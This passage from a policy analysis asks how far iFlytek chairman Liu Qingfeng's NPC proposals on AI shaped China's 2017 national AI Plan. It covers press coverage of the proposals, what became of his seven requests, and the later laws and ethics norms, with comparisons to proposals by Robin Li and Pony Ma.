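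Pony Ma's proposal covered more technologies. He asked the government to strengthen ethical regulation of big data, AI and gene editing (Meng, 2019, *China's tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*).

Liu did not discuss ethics, law or privacy in his long interview with China Electronics News that month. He may have raised them elsewhere, and what he discussed depended partly on the interviewer's questions. But press reports of his proposals mention ethics only as one item in a plan for building an industry, whereas Li and Pony Ma each made a separate proposal on it.

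All three men wanted China to succeed in AI. Li said that work on ethics would help build China's competitive advantage, and Pony Ma wrote that business competition in the digital era "cannot live without technology ethics". Liu had raised the subject two years before them, when China had no national AI plan and a single line in a proposed strategy was a reasonable place to start. An ethics programme inside a national strategy may get money and official attention that a separate one would not.

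The difference matters when ethics and growth conflict. Officials who treat ethics as part of an industrial strategy would ask how to make the Shanghai court system reliable enough for more courts to adopt. If they treated ethics as a separate task, they would first have to ask whether software should suggest prison sentences at all. Li's forbidden zones would let them answer no, but nothing in the reports of Liu's proposals would. Even so, Li relied largely on leading companies to put the principles into practice, and his three recommendations include no penalty for a company that ignores them.

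## How the proposals were reported and whether they were taken up

Newspapers treated Liu's proposals mainly as news about industry, schools or iFlytek's products. None of the headlines below mentioned AI ethics or laws to govern AI.

| Report | Headline | Space for law and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| China Science Daily, 2017, as reprinted | "AI Plus" should become a national strategy | A phrase on each |
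| China Daily, 2017 (Fan) | Executive calls for national lab devoted to speech-based AI | A phrase on law, nothing on ethics |
| China Daily, 2018 (Ma) | iFlytek developing AI-enabled system for legal purposes | No request on either |
| Yicai, 2018 (Tang) | China Should Teach Basic AI Courses in Grade School | Nothing |
| China Electronics News, 2019 (Xu) | 2019 is the first year of large-scale AI use | Nothing |

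Only the first headline conveys the scope of the 2017 proposal, and it may have been written by the university newspaper that shortened Zhao Guangli's article. Fan's headline on the same proposal mentioned only a laboratory in iFlytek's own field. The 2018 headline about "legal purposes" was about courts using AI, and Ma mentioned Liu's request as a deputy, for more AI specialists, only in the last sentence.

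Liu also competed for press attention with other business leaders who called for a national AI strategy. The deputy in the headline of Liu Zheng's China Daily article, "NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI", was Lei Jun, and the article does not mention Liu Qingfeng. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017) named the founders of Baidu, Xiaomi and the carmaker Geely among those pressing the government to act. Huanqiu, the website of the Global Times' Chinese edition, previewed Robin Li's proposals. AI ethics made a headline in 2019, but Meng's article was about Robin Li and Pony Ma.

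### What became of the seven requests

The 2017 Plan touched on all seven of the recommendations that Zhao names, though not always in the form Liu wanted.

| Liu's request | In the 2017 Plan | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| National AI laboratory | Turn existing state laboratories towards AI and build a few advanced research bases | A state key laboratory at iFlytek, December 2017 |
| Industry alliance | A national alliance of companies, universities and research institutes | The AI Industry Development Alliance, autumn 2017 |
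| Standards and test methods | Technical standards, test methods and a shared test platform | Industry ministry targets for 2020 |
| AI courses and public training | Courses in primary and secondary schools, AI degrees, retraining for workers | AI in the senior high school curriculum and a university action plan, 2018 |
| Social support and a legal framework | Research on liability and privacy; changes to insurance and social assistance | Separate laws and rules, but no general AI law by the end of 2025 |
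| Humanities research and ethical guidance | Research on ethics and a code of conduct for developers | Principles in 2019, norms in 2021, draft review measures in 2025 |
| Recruitment of talent from abroad | Recruitment of leading scientists, partly through existing schemes | Local funds, such as one in Wuhan, 2017 |

Liu had requested a national laboratory (国家实验室), and Ma wrote that the Ministry of Science and Technology had chosen Liu's company, iFlytek, to build China's first "national laboratory" for cognitive intelligence. iFlytek's own announcement called it a state key laboratory (国家重点实验室), which is a lower and much more common rank. Its subject was also narrower than the one Liu had proposed. English-language writers often do not distinguish the two ranks. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, an analysis of how the government began to carry out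 the Plan, count state key laboratories among Beijing's "national labs".

The alliance is the closest match. According to Triolo and Goodrich, the National Development and Reform Commission announced it in October 2017. More than 200 companies joined, iFlytek was among the leaders, and four state agencies were to oversee it. Companies could not have given it that official standing themselves, which partly answers the objection that Liu wanted the state to do their work. But Triolo and Goodrich doubted that the alliance would matter much, because similar bodies in other technologies had a mixed record of influencing policy.

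The State Council gave companies the primary role in standards for commercial products, much as the analyst Zhao Ziming had advised in 2017. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then set targets in a three-year plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96 percent across different settings, and 92 percent from five metres away. Machine translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85 percent. Such figures mean little unless everyone uses the same test, and the ministry also planned standard test data and an evaluation system.

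The education policies are weaker evidence of a response to Liu than their dates suggest. The Ministry of Education began revising the senior high school standard in 2013, well before his proposals. Its plan for universities, which CSET translated as the *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, lists implementing the 2017 Plan among its purposes.

The Plan's drafters could use the existing Thousand Talents programme for recruitment. Local governments added their own money. Triolo and Goodrich list a development zone in Wuhan that set aside 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation.

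### Law and ethics after 2017

The State Council's Plan was more specific about law than press reports of Liu's proposal were. In DigiChina's translation, it includes research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and a system for tracing responsibility. It gives priority to safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. At the official briefing on the Plan, a journalist asked about the controversy over a Baidu driverless car on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road.

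The drafters also included retraining and changes to social assistance, but the government did not adopt Liu's view that 77 percent of jobs might disappear. At the same briefing, published by the State Council of China, the vice-minister of science and technology, Li Meng, said that in the long run technology creates far more jobs than it destroys. He wanted the government to assess how AI would affect employment and adjust training accordingly.

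In March 2018 the science minister, Wan Gang, said China was working on laws and regulations to deal with AI's effects on ethics, privacy and national security, according to Shine's *New Generation of AI*. In 2021 China passed the two laws that Wang Xiaochuan of Sogou had asked for by name in 2019, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law. Officials also wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

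China still had no general AI law at the end of 2025, the year the Plan had set for the "initial establishment" of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms. That phrase is loose enough to cover a collection of narrower rules, and so is the "legal framework" Liu requested. The state had gone a long way towards providing rules that settled particular problems, so how far it met his request depends on whether he wanted rules of that kind or one law for the whole field.

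The first national statement on ethics came in June 2019, when an expert committee set up by the science ministry issued eight governance principles. The text, available on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, covers subjects including fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility. Under the principles, people should be able to withdraw permission to use their personal data, users of AI products should be told about the risks in advance, and developers should avoid data and platform monopolies. But the principles include no penalties and do not define any of the "forbidden zones" that Robin Li had wanted.

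The State Council had already decided in 2017 that China should have its first ethical norms by 2020, so the timing of Robin Li and Pony Ma's ethics proposals, three months before the principles, doesn't show that they prompted them. The gap between Liu's proposal and the Plan was only slightly longer, and it doesn't show that his proposal prompted the Plan either.

The expert committee followed the principles with a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021, covering the management, development, supply and use of AI. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other agencies published draft measures on ethics reviews for AI research and development. The draft requires work to be approved before it goes ahead, which makes it much closer to regulation than the "guidance" in Zhao's summary of Liu's proposal.

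### The slow arrival of "AI Plus"

The government did not take up Liu's slogan in 2017. The premier's 2019 phrase, "Smart Plus", was closer to Robin Li's language. According to Huanqiu, Li's third proposal in 2017 asked for a national action plan to promote a "智能+经济", or "Smart Plus economy". China Daily's report left that proposal out.

"AI Plus" entered the Government Work Report as a national initiative in March 2024, seven years after Liu's proposal. The Hong Kong government cites that report in a paper on its own AI policy. In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed opinions on carrying out the initiative in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In March 2026 the premier promised to deepen the initiative. Chen Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, expected it to be a main source of growth during the 2026–2030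 plan, according to China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026).

Liu used the name "AI Plus" early and can fairly claim to have been ahead of the government, but officials did not necessarily get it from him. Anyone familiar with "Internet Plus" could have come up with it, and by 2024 generative AI had given the government new reasons to promote AI.

The initiative did not give Liu everything he wanted, either. *AI将成为全民智能助手* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Liu, still a deputy, asked the state to include AI services in its basic public health programme. He had proposed AI diagnosis for rural areas eight years earlier and was still seeking a permanent place for it in public health care.

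His 2019 request to treat AI as infrastructure also followed official language and supported a policy the leadership had already announced. Party leaders had listed AI as "new infrastructure" at their economic conference in December 2018. By the session in March, China Electronics News was running a comment calling 2019 a crucial year for building new infrastructure.

### Whether Liu influenced the 2017 Plan

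The state adopted much of what Liu asked for, but it might have done so without him. His influence would be more plausible if drafting began after he spoke, if the Plan repeated distinctive wording from his proposals, if few others had made the same requests, or if officials credited him.

Liu cannot have persuaded the government to write an AI plan, because it had already decided to do so before his press conference. At the July 2017 briefing, Li Meng said that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians had proposed a major AI research programme in July 2016, eight months before the press conference, and that the leadership had quickly accepted the idea and decided to prepare a national plan. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence technology, gives the same month in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) and adds that the plan built on earlier research led by Pan Yunhe, an AI specialist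 at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. She thinks that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 helped to prompt the decision, and that the Obama administration's AI plans later that year added to the sense that China was behind.

Work on a national AI plan was well advanced by the time Liu spoke. Pan (2016) had already published suggestions for China in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*. On 11 March 2017, four days after Liu met the press, Wan Gang announced that the government was drafting the plan and expected to release it soon after the session. The South China Morning Post reported that he also promised a special fund for basic research and core technology.

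Liu could still have affected the details, because the State Council did not complete the Plan until 8 July. Li Meng said that several hundred experts, including some from companies he did not name, helped research and draft it. If iFlytek was one of those companies, its experts had a more direct way to influence the text than a proposal to the NPC.

The wording offers little evidence of whether the Plan drew on Liu's proposal, because the phrases they share are stock phrases in Chinese policy. Liu's title called for systematic planning and an accelerated "layout" (布局), and he wanted China to seize the commanding heights of the global industry. The Chinese text of the Plan similarly refers to a systematic layout "at the level of national strategy" and to seizing a strategic opportunity. Kania notes that the government's science plan of August 2016 already referred to seizing the "high ground".

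Liu also wanted the laboratory to support innovation "at source" (源头创新), and the Plan has a passage on increasing the supply of AI "innovation sources". This resemblance is a little more specific, but such wording is still common in discussions of original research. A shared distinctive definition or unusual sequence of measures would be better evidence, but a newspaper summary of Liu's proposal is too short to reveal one.

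Others had made many of the same requests. Lei Jun had asked for a national strategy, Deng Zhonghan for a national laboratory, and Robin Li for a national action plan, more sharing of industrial data, and cooperation between AI companies and other industries. According to the South China Morning Post, the founders of Baidu, Xiaomi and Geely wanted the government to bring Chinese companies together on AI research, which is much of what an alliance would do. On law, the Plan's passage about responsibility and privacy is closer to the Beijing Youth Daily commentary of 7 March than to anything in the reports on Liu.

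Many of the ideas were older still. The Wilson Center (2017) traces significant state support for AI to a science plan of February 2006, which prioritised smart sensors, robots and virtual reality. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, found that crucial parts of the 2017 Plan came from earlier science and technology plans. Ministries had their own reasons to bring these ideas together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing's AI Strategy* interprets the Plan partly as the science ministry's attempt to regain control of high-tech policy.

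Li Meng credited the academicians and the central leadership in his account, and did not mention Liu or any other deputy. The government did recognise iFlytek in November 2017, making it part of a "national team" with responsibility for voice technology. iFlytek's Hu Yu also joined the committee that advises the science ministry on the Plan. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* counts 27 members, only five of them from industry. From then on, iFlytek could advise the ministry directly, so any effect of Liu's 2018 and 2019 proposals is even harder to separate from the company's other influence.

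### What a ministry's reply could show

No ministry is known to have published a reply to Liu's suggestions. Such replies are hard to search for, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that officials ignored him.

A ministry could reply warmly to a suggestion that had not influenced it. In 2025 a city deputy in Shenzhen suggested using AI to monitor construction sites. The city's environment bureau praised the suggestion as scientific and forward-looking and said that it showed the way for the bureau's work. It then explained that it already had a remote monitoring platform covering more than 300 sites, with AI that checked video for exposed soil and other problems. The deputy had clearly raised a subject that the bureau cared about, but he had not given it the idea. A reply to Liu would be useful if it showed that a ministry had changed something after reading his suggestion or had already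 planned to do what he asked.

Robin Li, another technology executive, made a proposal on low-altitude airspace in 2016. The civil aviation authority sent him a long, technical reply about what it was already doing to make flights more punctual. Li told Huanqiu that his proposals had generally led ministries to improve their work.

Li's "China Brain" proposal is more likely than Liu's to have influenced the 2017 Plan, because he made it in 2015, before the government decided to write an AI plan. Kania reports that Li wanted extensive state investment, would have welcomed military funding, and asked the government to help capable companies build open AI platforms. She notes the resemblance between the 2017 Plan and his proposal but leaves open whether it was a coincidence. The government later assigned the "national team" to build such platforms, so iFlytek benefited from a policy that Li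 had proposed two years before Liu proposed "AI Plus".

Li himself claimed only that Baidu's deep-learning laboratory was a response to "China Brain". A single laboratory is far less than he had asked for, but setting it up was a definite decision by a named agency. Liu could make a similar claim about iFlytek's cognitive-intelligence laboratory, which the science ministry approved nine months after he had asked for a national one, but that claim would be open to the same doubt.
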